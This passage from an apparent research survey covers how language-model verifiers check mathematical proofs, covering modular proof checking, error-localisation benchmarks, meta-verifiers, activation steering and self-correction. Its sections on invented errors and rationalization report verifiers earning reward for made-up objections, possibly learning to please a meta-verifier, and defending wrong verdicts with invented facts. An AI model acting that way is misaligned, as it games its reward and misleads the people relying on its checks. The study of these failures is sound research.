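4. *Repetition.* The whole process runs *k* times, and a step counts as wrong if any run rejects it. The proof passes only if every run accepts it.

For the cosine solution, one module might conclude that cos 208° = cos(−28°) and give the false identity as its proof. The module check should reject that module. The next module assumes the result and uses cos(−θ) = cos θ to reach cos 28°, so it should pass. The calibrator must then mark both steps as wrong, because under Hard2Verify's rule, a step that depends on an error is also wrong.

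The published example is a solution to an olympiad problem about a set *S* of numbers. An early result shows that *S* can't contain both *d* and −*d*. A later lemma wrongly treats this as meaning that all nonzero members of *S* have the same sign. The set {1, −2} is a counterexample. A reader can easily miss the error in a long proof, but the module check puts the earlier statement next to the argument that misuses it.

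Barkallah and colleagues also prove that if every module is short and inherits assumptions through only a few levels, the text needed for each check has a fixed maximum length, however many modules the proof has. In the Hard2Verify translations, module checks did not get longer as proofs got longer. The theorem assumes that a good translation exists and doesn't guarantee that the model will judge the modules correctly.

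A test on Hard2Verify compared the modular method with a single reading of the original proof, using GPT-5.4 mini for both. With *k* = 8, both found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular method wrongly flagged 28% fewer sound steps per proof.

### Which part produces the gain?

At the same *k*, the modular method and the simpler one use different amounts of computation. A Hard2Verify proof has about ten modules, and the modular method needs one call to check each module's translation and another to check its argument, while the simpler method uses one call for the whole proof. Barkallah and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the modular method one at a time to see which mattered.

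| Version | Result on Hard2Verify |
|---|---|
| No comparison of the translation with the original | Slightly worse than the full method, better than a single reading |
| No separate module checks | Worse than the full method, better than a single reading |
| No independent judgement by the calibrator | Worse than a single reading |
| No translation, one call per original step with the whole solution in view | Higher precision but much lower recall |
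| No translation, one call per original step without the rest of the solution | Worse than with the whole solution in view |

In the second row, the model used one call to look for errors in both the original steps and the translation, and it still did better than when it read the original alone. Stating the assumptions and conclusions clearly therefore seems to help even when the model doesn't check the modules separately. Some of the benefit could also arise because the model had already worked through the proof once to translate it.

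More calls alone don't explain the gain. Checking the original steps one at a time took about as many calls as checking the modules, but it needed six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as many wrong steps as one ordinary reading. This result is less favourable to separate checks than Graph of Verification's result on ProcessBench, though the models, solutions and labelling rules all differ.

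The calibrator matters a great deal, partly because of how the benchmark defines an error. A module check assumes that earlier results are true, so it shouldn't reject a sound step that depends on a false one. Without the calibrator's own grading, many of these steps would probably count as missed errors. Objections to harmless omissions or translation faults would also remain. The experiments don't test the calibrator on errors found by an ordinary reading, so it is unclear how much of the gain a second review would produce without translation.

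### Research papers and refereed proofs

Barkallah and colleagues built two benchmarks to test the method on research mathematics. The first, ArxivMathGradingBench, has 100 papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors later acknowledged in revision notes. The verifier reads the uncorrected version of each paper and lists where it finds errors. In one paper, the author had overlooked an equation in the proof of a lemma and no longer knew whether the main result was true.

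The modular method found more of the known errors than an ordinary reading and reported fewer other errors. Yet with GPT-5.4 mini and *k* = 8, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors and reported several errors per paper that matched no revision note. Some of these may be real errors that the authors never noticed or mentioned, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. A report also counts as a match if it names the right place, such as Lemma 5, even if its objection to that lemma is mistaken. The modular method kept its lead on a subset of 35 papers with both a smaller and a larger version of GPT-5.4.

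The second benchmark, FirstProofGradingBench, also requires the right reason for a verdict. It uses AI-written proofs from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research and referee the solutions. Barkallah and colleagues kept 16 proofs on which the referees agreed. Thirteen of these were flawed, with 24 separate errors in total. The researchers switched to GPT-5.5 and let both methods search the web. Both methods also had to check definitions, look for counterexamples, and confirm that every cited theorem applied and that the proof answered the original question.

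In a single run, the modular method found 66% of the errors and ordinary reading found 54%, with precision of 77% and 76%. There were only 24 errors, so the difference is about three errors. More runs raised the modular method's share to 71% but hardly changed that of ordinary reading, which was probably missing the same errors each time. Only three of the proofs were correct, too few to estimate how often either method would reject a correct proof.

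## When does a written check fail to support the verdict?

FirstProofGradingBench gives credit only when a verifier finds a known error and objects for the right reason. Most benchmarks compare only the verdict or the step number, so a verifier can score well even if its written check is wrong. The verifier may name the right step for the wrong reason, report a problem that doesn't exist, or repeat the solution's argument as though repeating it confirmed it. It may also be so strict or so lenient that the written check makes little difference to the verdict.

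### The right step for a wrong reason

Suppose a verifier rejects step 2 of the cosine solution "because 208° is greater than 180°". It identifies the correct step for the wrong reason, since the limit of 180 applies to *n*, not to intermediate angles. Localisation F1 would still give this answer full credit.

In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) found cases where a critic named the right step but corrected it wrongly. In a problem about handshakes, the critic and the human annotators both placed the error in step 2, but the critic misunderstood the mistake, and its corrected solution gave 22 handshakes instead of 12. In another case, the critic named the right step in a sum of powers of ½ but gave an incorrect total, 2047/2048, as its correction.

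They therefore changed the ProcessBench scoring so that the critic must also write a correction that leads to a valid solution, but may name a step one away from the labelled step, because the exact position of the error is often debatable. In a problem about remainders, for example, the error could lie in the step that identifies a repeating pattern or in the next step, which applies it.

The published scores combine both changes, so they don't isolate the effect of requiring a correction. They can be roughly compared with the ordinary scores that Zhou and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Zheng and colleagues measured for o1-mini.

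| Critic | GSM8K: ordinary | GSM8K: stricter | Omni-MATH: ordinary | Omni-MATH: stricter | Average of four subsets: ordinary | Average of four subsets: stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 75.2 | 68.9 | 51.8 | 20.0 | 59.7 | 41.3 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.0 | 82.4 | 38.6 | 87.9 | 65.2 |

The scores are much lower under the new rule, even though its one-step tolerance should raise them. But the prompts differ, and the drop is far larger on the hard problems, where a critic may understand the error and still be unable to finish the solution. The rule can also be too lenient, since a critic that gives the bad reason about 208° could still pass by solving the cosine problem from scratch and reaching 152.

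Tang and colleagues used the same idea in training. Their method, SCRIT, trains Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on critiques it wrote itself while referring to a correct solution. The model then checks the correction in each critique, and only critiques whose corrections pass are used for training. About half of the 665,000 critiques passed, with rates ranging from 92% for GSM8K problems to 27% for olympiad problems. Training raised average F1 across PRM800K and ProcessBench from 37.8 to 45.0 under the stricter rule. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 training examples, leaving out the check on corrections lowered F1 from 40.2 to 37.2. Requiring a valid correction therefore seems to help the critic learn, though modestly.

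*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares verifiers' scores with and without the explanation. Experts analysed 888 AI-written proofs of university-level results and marked the first *fatal* error, one that invalidates the whole argument, separately from slips that a minor correction would fix. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, then compared each verifier's explanation with the experts' analysis. It agreed with human graders on this task 96.7% of the time. The table shows percentages for five of the eleven verifiers.

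| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected with a matching explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5 | 55.2 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with an explanation that didn't match the experts' analysis. For Claude Opus 4.8 the share was about one in thirteen, but that model rejected far fewer invalid proofs. Across all eleven verifiers, counting only rejections with a good explanation lowered the average rejection rate for invalid proofs by 12.3 percentage points. These figures combine cases where the verifier picked the wrong step with cases where it found the right step but gave a wrong reason, so they give only an upper limit on how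 often the second happened.

### Errors that don't exist

In one ProcessBench solution, a rectangle measures 4 yards by 5 yards. Qwen3-8B rejected a correct step because of how it matched the two numbers to length and width in the diagram, although the area is 20 square yards either way. Because the solution is correct, any benchmark will count this invented error as a false alarm. If a verifier invents an error in a flawed solution, however, its verdict is still right, and the mistake goes unnoticed unless someone reads the explanation.

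Training can reward such inventions. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and give it a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). If an expert gave the proof a score *s* and the verifier gave it *s*′, the reward for the score was

*R*(score) = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

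Suppose a proof should score 0.5 because it leaves out a small case. A verifier that misses the omission, reports a division by zero that isn't in the proof, and gives a score of 0.5 still receives the full reward of 1.

To prevent this, they trained a second model, a *meta-verifier*, to check the first one's work:

1. Experts read the verifier's analyses and scored their quality as 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. The meta-verifier learned to predict these scores. It reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, and checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the verifier's score.
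3. The verifier's training continued with a new reward, *R* = *R*(format) × *R*(score) × *R*(meta), where *R*(meta) is the quality score from the meta-verifier. *R*(format) is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise.

Because the parts are multiplied, the analysis with the imaginary division by zero would now earn nothing if the meta-verifier gave it a 0.

On a validation set, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier both supplied the reward and measured this quality, so the verifier could have learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rated highly but experts would not accept.

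Kong and colleagues found a small improvement in the verdicts too. They rewarded one verifier for its verdict alone and another for its explanation as well. The second rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for the first, and accepted slightly more of the valid ones (66.1% compared with 65.5%). The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference amounts to only a few proofs. It could still be real, because Kong and colleagues' reward model compared the explanation with an expert's analysis, which includes errors that the verifier missed, while the DeepSeek meta-verifier mainly judges the problems that the verifier reported.

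Work on judges of general chat responses is consistent with Kong and colleagues' result. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) measured how well a judge's reasons agree with human ones and found that training on verdicts alone reduced this agreement. Rewarding both the verdict and the reasons raised accuracy on two benchmarks by an average of 5% over rewarding verdicts alone. *R-Align* (2026) uses a stricter reward, which is 1 only if the verdict is right and a second model approves the reasoning.

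Meta-verification can also help label new proofs. Shao and colleagues collect several analyses of a proof, and the meta-verifier reviews each analysis that reports a problem several times. An analysis counts as valid if most of its reviews confirm the problem. The proof gets the lowest score that any analysis gave, provided enough valid analyses support that score. If the reviews confirm no problem, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to an expert or are discarded. Suppose three of eight analyses give a proof 0 and the reviews confirm two of them. If the rule requires two valid analyses, the proof gets 0, but if it requires three, the case is unclear. A simpler rule that rejected a proof whenever any check reported an error would let one invented error sink a correct proof. In the last two rounds of training, this meta-verification procedure replaced all human labels.

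An ordinary test can replace the meta-verifier when the solution is a computer program. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a verifier that rejects a program must also explain the suspected failure and supply code that generates an input on which the program should fail. An external judge checks that input, so an invented bug is easy to expose. A verifier can likewise support an objection to a false identity with a counterexample. A missing argument in a proof usually has no counterexample, so somebody still has to judge whether it matters.

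### Repeating the solution instead of checking it

A verifier can mark a step correct without testing it, as Qwen3-8B did when it accepted *x* + 44 in place of *x* + 59. Similarly, Tang and colleagues found that their critic, when given a correct solution for comparison, sometimes approved all the intermediate steps and then marked the last step wrong because the answers differed. On the cosine problem, such a critic would approve the false identity in step 2 and mark an error only at the end, because 28 did not match 152.

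In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), reviewers examined the written reasons of models that judged programs and other answers, and sorted them by whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the code. For two of the model pairings tested on programming problems, 92% to 100% of the wrong acceptances relied on shortcuts, most often restating the other model's claims. Reviewers also called 30% to 75% of one weak judge's correct rejections "lucky" because nothing in the text justified them.

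Models that solve problems also spend much of their time checking results they already have. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, examined how often these checks change anything. They collected four reasoning models' solutions to problems from MATH and three sets of competition problems, and had GPT-5 label the passages in which a model reflected on its own work. A passage was a *rethink* if the model changed its approach and a *recheck* if it tested an earlier result. A recheck was *corrective* if it found an error and *confirmatory* otherwise.

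Reflection often took up a third or more of the steps, and its share was highest on the MATH problems, which are easier than most of the others. For Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of the reflection passages were rechecks. About 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed the earlier result.

The 85% to 95% of rechecks that were confirmatory weren't necessarily empty. Suppose a model rechecks 1,000 results, of which 50 are wrong. A perfect checker would find all 50 errors and confirm the other 950 results, so 95% of its rechecks would be confirmatory. A checker that only repeated the earlier argument would confirm all 1,000. The percentage therefore barely distinguishes a perfect checker from a useless one. Telling them apart requires knowing how many of the 50 wrong results each one confirmed, but the labels don't separate confirmations of wrong results from confirmations of correct ones.

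Long and colleagues showed that many rechecks are unnecessary. They stored past rechecks along with whether each had found an error. When a model began a new recheck, their system looked up similar ones, and if those had rarely found anything, it inserted a short instruction to move on. This shortened the solutions by up to 20.3% without reducing accuracy. The system chose which rechecks to skip, so the result doesn't suggest that a model could do without all of them.

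A check can avoid repeating the original argument by starting from the answer instead of the problem. *SVSR* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for models that handle images and text to check their own answers. In *direct derivation*, the model works forward from the problem to see whether it reaches the same result. In *proof by contradiction*, it assumes that the result is right and looks for a conflict. For the cosine problem, direct derivation would retrace the route from 568° to 208° and beyond, and the model may accept the false identity again. Proof by contradiction would start from *n* = 28 and reach a conflict, because cos 28° is positive while cos 568° is negative.

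Direct derivation gave more accurate verdicts overall but was strongly biased towards confirming the answer. Proof by contradiction gave more balanced verdicts. Qian and colleagues suggest that the earlier steps influence a forward derivation, whereas an argument by contradiction starts from a different point. They also warn that accuracy can mislead when most answers are right, because a checker can then score well by confirming every answer.

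The paper gives no figures for this comparison, so the size of the bias is unknown. The training data for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, mixed the two methods at random. After training, the model detected 69% of its own errors, up from 48%, but the training also changed much else, so this doesn't show that contradiction caused the improvement.

### Too strict or too lenient

Some verifiers differ mainly in how readily they object. On the university-level proofs, GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs and accepted 112 invalid ones. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a smaller model, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones. In 94 of its 95 wrong rejections, GPT-5.5 treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation, as a serious error. Verifiers usually lean towards leniency, as the earlier experiments with lenient judges showed.

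Zhou and colleagues call this tendency *strictness* and use it to classify a verifier's mistakes as *under-critical* (missed errors) or *over-critical* (false alarms). They use a separate category, inaccurate step identification, for cases where the verifier rejects a flawed solution but names the wrong step.

When they read Qwen3-8B's mistaken checks, the text often seemed to justify a verdict that the model had already reached. They therefore looked for a sign of the verdict just before the model began to write about a step. A language model computes a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, for each token at each of its layers. Checks of this kind usually have one paragraph per step, so they examined the hidden state at the blank line before each paragraph:

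1. They took 500 flawed solutions and had the model check each one 16 times.
2. They kept the solutions for which at least one check named the right step and at least one accepted everything.
3. For the paragraph on the faulty step, they recorded the hidden state at the preceding blank line.
4. They averaged these states separately for the checks that rejected the step and those that accepted it, and subtracted the second average from the first.

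The result is a direction, *d*, that points from acceptance towards rejection. A second direction, from 500 correct solutions, points from false alarms towards correct acceptance. To test whether these directions affect the verdict, Zhou and colleagues *steered* the model by adding one of them to the hidden state *h* at every blank line as the model wrote:

*h*′ = ‖*h*‖ × (*h* + α*d*) / ‖*h* + α*d*‖

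Here α sets the strength, and the rest of the formula keeps the length of *h* unchanged.

On the MATH problems in ProcessBench, the strict direction reduced under-critical mistakes by up to 33.3%, and the lenient direction reduced over-critical mistakes by up to 56.5%. The effect was strongest around layer 22 of 36. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports a similar depth for 41 judges that choose between two responses, where edits to the internal activations first changed the verdict at a median of 58% of the way through the network.

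Making a verifier stricter on every solution also makes it reject more correct ones. Zhou and colleagues' full method, VerifySteer, therefore uses a small classifier to estimate from the hidden states whether the solution is correct, then chooses the strict direction, the lenient direction or neither. It also leaves the hidden state at a blank line unchanged if that state already points in the right direction. The table shows the effect on localisation, with ProcessBench figures averaged over the four subsets. FARE-20B is a model trained as a verifier.

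| Verifier and benchmark | Correct solutions accepted: before | After | Errors located: before | After | F1: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ProcessBench | 60.5 | 68.8 | 16.0 | 19.1 | 25.1 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, ProcessBench | 83.2 | 83.7 | 60.6 | 63.7 | 69.9 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning, Hard2Verify | 78.6 | 76.2 | 18.0 | 21.5 | 29.1 | 33.4 |
| FARE-20B, Hard2Verify | 76.2 | 81.0 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 41.5 | 51.1 |

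Localisation improved in every case, but by only about 3 points for the Qwen models. For Qwen3-8B on ProcessBench, a majority vote among four ordinary checks did equally well (72.2) but used about four times the computation. On Hard2Verify, voting hardly increased the share of errors located, presumably because the checks were all lenient in the same way.

The experiment leaves open whether the model reaches its verdict before writing the check, and whether the check affects that verdict. By the time the model reaches the blank line, it has read the whole solution, so the hidden state might reflect an error it has already detected. Steering also changed the text of the check as well as the verdict. When the steered model checked the step that gave *x* + 44, it worked out that −16 + 100 is 84, subtracted 25 and got *x* + 59. The added direction may have caused the model to do the arithmetic,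 and the arithmetic may then have led to the rejection.

### Does the verdict depend on the check?

Sometimes the written check and the verdict visibly disagree, so the verdict clearly didn't follow from the check. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) lists several claims that a model labeled "supported" even though it had concluded in its reasoning that the evidence refuted them. When the check and the verdict agree, one has to intervene to find out whether the check led to the verdict.

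The most direct test would change a recomputed value. Suppose a verifier checks step 2 of the cosine solution and writes that cos 208° is −0.883 and cos 28° is +0.883. An experimenter stops it before it reaches a verdict, changes −0.883 to +0.883 and lets it continue. If the verdict depends on the comparison, the verifier should now accept the step. Likewise, changing one of two equal values so that they differ should lead it to reject a correct step.

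If the verifier still rejects step 2, it may not have used the number, or it may have detected that the number was wrong, as a good verifier should. The test would therefore work better with values that the model can't easily compute without writing out the steps, such as the output of a long program. It would also need a comparison with harmless edits, because any interruption might change some verdicts.

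Nobody seems to have published this test for a verifier of mathematical solutions. Two experiments described earlier come close. Zhao and colleagues withheld the output of GenPRM's code, and Lee and colleagues gave verifiers false reference answers. But withholding an output doesn't show what the model would do with a wrong one, and verifiers are given reference answers rather than working them out themselves.

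Two related studies looked at tasks outside mathematics. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) changed the labels attached to summaries but not the summaries themselves. The judges' explanations often changed to fit the new labels, which suggests that the explanations were justifications for conclusions based on something else. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) tracked the answer a model would give at successive points in its reasoning. On average, the models wrote another 760 tokens after their answer had changed for the last time. Those models were solving problems rather than checking solutions, but the same method could show when a verifier's verdict stops changing.

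The closest experiment is in *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), which studied fact-checking by LLaDA, a model that can fill in the words of a text in any order. This lets experimenters fix the verdict and have the model write the justification, or fix the justification and have it write the verdict. When given a wrong verdict, the model defended it in half of the cases, using faulty logic in 37% and invented facts in 13%. When it was given corrupted justifications, the accuracy of its verdicts fell sharply to 57.3%.

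LLaDA usually settled on a verdict within the first few steps of filling in the text, but a bad justification could still change that verdict. A written check can therefore matter even when there is an early signal like the one Zhou and colleagues found. It is an open question whether this also holds for mathematical verifiers, because they write from left to right and can often test a claim by calculation.

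## Does knowing where the error lies help to correct answers and train models?

When a verifier correctly rejects a solution, a system can discard it and generate a new one. If the verifier also names the first error, the system can keep the steps before it and rewrite only the rest. A fair test of what the location adds would compare these two approaches using the same correct verdicts and the same amount of computation. Few experiments do this, and the results depend a good deal on how reliable the verdicts are.

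### Correcting a mistake at a known location

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) treated finding a mistake and correcting it as separate tasks. They had PaLM 2, a Google model, write 2,186 step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle: sorting words alphabetically, following objects as people swap them, ordering objects from clues, multi-step arithmetic, and closing nested brackets. A program marked the first mistake in most of the bracket solutions. At least three people marked it in each of the others, and they almost always agreed. GPT-4 did best of the five models tested on this benchmark, BIG-Bench Mistake, but even when it judged one step at a time, it gave the right step number, or correctly reported no mistake, only 53% of the time.

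Correction worked better. Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the location of the first mistake in its own solution and used a simple procedure called backtracking:

1. Keep all the steps before the mistake.
2. Generate the faulty step again with some randomness, up to eight times, until the new version differs from the old one.
3. Generate the remaining steps from there.

The model received no explanation of the mistake. For comparison, the team also backtracked from a random location. The table shows the percentages of wrong answers that became right and of right answers that became wrong.

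| Task | Wrong answers corrected: true location | Random location | Right answers lost: true location | Random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Swapped objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Ordering from clues | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| Brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

PaLM 2 corrected between 1.7 and 3.5 times as many answers when given the true location of the error as when given a random one. The advantage was largest for the bracket puzzles, whose solutions averaged 24.5 steps, so a randomly chosen step was seldom the one with the error. But PaLM 2 still made a good part of the gain with random locations, which suggests that some of it came from trying again. The study did not include a condition in which PaLM 2 started over from the beginning.

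Even with the true error locations, backtracking lost some right answers, because a solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step and the second attempt may go worse than the first. These losses matter most when the model is already accurate. On the swapped objects task, Tyen and colleagues calculate that backtracking would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower one of 99% to 92.8%, with the break-even point at about 87%. A system that also knew which final answers were right could leave those solutions unchanged.

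The team then simulated less accurate verifiers by replacing some of the true locations with wrong ones. The gains outweighed the losses on most tasks once 60% to 70% of the locations were right, but no model in the study was that accurate overall. For each of the five tasks, the team also trained a small classifier on the other four and tested it on the one left out. The classifier located mistakes better than prompting the much larger PaLM 2 did on four of the five tasks, but its best score was only 38%.

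Newer reasoning models do much better on the same benchmark. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested several in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. Averaged over the five tasks, o3 scored 84% and the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 77%, compared with 40% for GPT-4 when it read each solution once. Word sorting was still the hardest task for o3, at 64%. The best models are therefore at least as accurate as backtracking seemed to require, though that estimate came from PaLM 2's corrections and may not hold for other models. These puzzles are also much easier to check than the proofs in Hard2Verify, where the first error is still hard to find.

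### How much a location can save

Suppose a solution has ten steps, numbered from 1, and the first error is in step 8. Resampling from step 8 keeps seven steps and rewrites three. If 60% of the new endings are correct, the system writes an average of 3 / 0.6 = 5 steps for each correct solution. If it starts over instead and succeeds 40% of the time, it writes an average of 10 / 0.4 = 25 steps. Neither figure includes the computation used for checking.

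Now suppose the verifier names step 8 but the first error is in step 5. The seven steps the system keeps include the error and two steps that may depend on it, so every new ending starts from a false result. If only 5% of these endings recover, each correct solution takes an average of 3 / 0.05 = 60 steps, which is worse than starting over. The opposite mistake does less harm. If the verifier names step 5 when the first error is in step 8, the system rewrites six steps instead of three, but all the steps it keeps are correct.

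Reasoning models can sometimes recover from an error left in their reasoning. von Recum and colleagues took correct reasoning by nine open models on 600 competition problems, interrupted it at five points and inserted material such as a wrong step or a false mathematical fact. Each model then continued its own reasoning eight times. In most cases, at least five of the eight continuations still reached the right answer. Larger models recovered more often, and early interruptions did more damage.

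Recovery often began with an expression of doubt such as "wait". Recovering from some irrelevant or misleading insertions more than tripled the length of the reasoning. The experiment probably overstates how easily models recover, because every model had already solved all the problems and another model had written the wrong steps. A model may be more likely to accept its own mistakes.

### Locating errors in one's own reasoning

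In the 2023 experiments, people told the model where its mistake was. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, had models locate their own errors. Their method, Thought-ICS, makes the model write one step at a time and mark where each step ends. If a verifier rejects the final answer, the same model reads its numbered steps and identifies the first wrong one. The system deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from there. The process stops when the verifier accepts the answer, the model can't find an error, or the process reaches the limit on attempts.

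In the *oracle-verified* condition, a comparison with the known right answer determines whether to continue. Thought-ICS averaged 67.2% accuracy across seven models, compared with 48.1% for a version in which the model wrote ordinary text and located the error by quoting the faulty passage. That version often had to start over because the quotation did not exactly match the text.

Much of this success could come from repeated guessing, because the process stops as soon as the model gives the right answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, Llama 3B's score rose from 20% to 63%. A model that guessed at random ten times would pick the right option at least once 94% of the time. The experiment has no condition in which the model starts over each time with the same access to the right answer, so it can't show how much knowing the error's location helped.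 Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that resampling may explain the gains.

The results offer some evidence that the quality of the location matters. Three stronger models supplied reference locations, and all three agreed on the step in 51% of cases. With separate steps, models named the reference step or an earlier one in 60% to 80% of cases, compared with 30% to 45% for ordinary text. Doing so left no error in the part they kept. Attempts that resumed from sound steps were 2 to 4 times as likely to succeed as attempts that kept an error. Success was rare either way, so the overall difference was only about 5 percentage points. Part of that difference may be due to the problems themselves, since an error that is easy to locate may also be easy to correct.

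In the *self-verified* condition, the model judges its own answers. With a single check per attempt, it rejected 68% of its wrong answers but also 33% of its right ones. By the end, it had changed 10.9% of the initially right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 6.2% of the initially wrong ones. Sampling nine checks and rejecting an answer only if all nine judged it wrong reduced the share of right answers rejected to about 5%, but the method still made more answers wrong (6.0%) than it corrected (3.5%).

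The share of initially right answers that became wrong depended on how the process ended. It was 2.5% when the verifier eventually accepted an answer, 51% when the verifier rejected an answer but the model then found no faulty step, and 77% when the model used up all its attempts. Samanta and colleagues therefore return to the first answer in the last two cases. Even a failure to locate an error is useful, because it suggests that the rejection may have been a false alarm.

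With this rule, gpt-oss-120b averaged 74.6% on six benchmarks without access to the right answers, up from 55.3% with ordinary solutions. Most of that gain came from writing the solution one step at a time, which alone raised the average to 71.7%. Locating and correcting errors added about 3 points. The step-by-step solutions may have done better simply because the model had more room to finish, since they could run to 100 steps while ordinary solutions were limited to 2,048 tokens.

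### Checking key claims with mathematical tools

A more reliable verdict should make self-correction safer, and running code can supply part of that verdict. AGPV, the method in *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, turns a solution into an ordered list of key claims, including requirements that the solution may never state, such as "these are all the roots". The model then checks the claims in order, using Python for calculations, and stops at the first one that fails. A separate model call summarises what went wrong, and the model keeps the valid reasoning and redoes the rest. This cycle runs up to three times.

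Four models attempted 170 competition problems without extended reasoning, and AGPV raised their average accuracy from 42.2% to 63.8%. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises its whole solution and rewrites it, raised it to 50.3%. AGPV corrected 152 of the 393 wrong answers and made only 5 of the 287 correct answers wrong.

The paper also tests several changes, including having the verifier continue past the first failed claim. These tests used a newer version of DeepSeek Flash.

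| Version | Problems solved (%) | Tokens per problem (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Full AGPV | 77.1 | 154 |
| Continues checking after the first failed claim | 74.1 | 227 |
| No prompt to look for omissions | 72.4 | 198 |
| No list of key claims before checking | 71.8 | 245 |
| No mathematical tools | 67.1 | 55 |

Stopping at the first failed claim cut the number of tokens by about a third. The gain in accuracy was five problems out of 170 in a single run, so it could be chance. The tools account for 17 problems, more than any other part. None of these versions gives the model only the verdict that its answer is wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how much knowing the error's location adds to that verdict.

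The tools sometimes solve the whole problem in the course of checking a claim. One problem asks for the number of ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20. DeepSeek Pro first answered 28 because its solution wrongly ruled out placing 6 next to 1. To check the claim, the verifier ran a program that listed every valid arrangement and found 56. The remaining task was to correct the solution to match this answer. Part of AGPV's gain therefore comes from having a reference answer, which the verifier computes itself in this case.

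A verifier can also accept a wrong answer after checking it with a program. In another problem, the task was to find all the remainders that a certain expression in *n* can leave when divided by 32, where *n* is a positive integer. The verifier tried *n* = 1 to 50, found that the results matched the solution's revised list, and accepted it. But *n* = 51 gives a remainder missing from the list. Across all four models, about a quarter of the solutions that passed AGPV's first check had a wrong final answer.

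AGPV also needs more computation than simpler methods. With DeepSeek Flash and a budget of 40,000 tokens per problem for correction, Self-Refine solved 59.4% of the problems and AGPV solved 54.7%. AGPV overtook Self-Refine at about 61,000 tokens, and at 90,000 it solved 65.9% compared with Self-Refine's 61.8%. The lead at larger budgets is harder to interpret because Self-Refine stopped after three rounds, used only about 36,000 tokens on average, and might have improved if allowed to use the rest of its budget.

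*BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines a forward check with a backward one. The forward check goes through the key claims in order, as AGPV does. The backward check starts from the final answer and tests it against the conditions in the problem. A solution has to pass both, and any revision cancels its earlier passes.

Across seven model settings, BiVerify raised average accuracy on the same kinds of problems from 45.6% to 65.7%. The forward check alone reached 61.4% and the backward check alone 54.4%. The backward check can show that an answer is wrong without locating the faulty step. The forward check may have done better because it locates that step, or because it also looks for missing cases. Zou and colleagues did not separately test stopping at the first failed claim.

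BiVerify did not help the strongest solver, DeepSeek Flash with extended reasoning, which scored 88.8% both before and after. Self-Refine lowered its score to 83.5%. The model had little room to improve, and it may already have found the errors it could detect.

### How much detail does the feedback need?

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) gave GPT-4 correct verdicts on its answers and varied how much detail came with them. The model attempted 100 problems of each of four kinds. The Game of 24 requires combining four numbers to make 24. Graph colouring requires colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. Blocksworld requires a sequence of moves that rearranges a set of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with its vocabulary disguised.

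A program checked each answer, and GPT-4 had up to 15 attempts. With each new attempt, it received its earlier answers and feedback on them. The feedback either just marked the answer wrong, described the first error, or listed every error. In another condition, GPT-4 received only the original problem each time, until the program accepted an answer. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

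| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Correct verdict only | First error described | All errors listed | Fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 |

When GPT-4 checked its own answers, it did worse than a single attempt on three of the four tasks. It rejected 97% of valid plans in Mystery Blocksworld and 96% of valid colourings, so it kept replacing good answers with worse ones. It rejected 21% of valid answers in the Game of 24 and 15% in Blocksworld.

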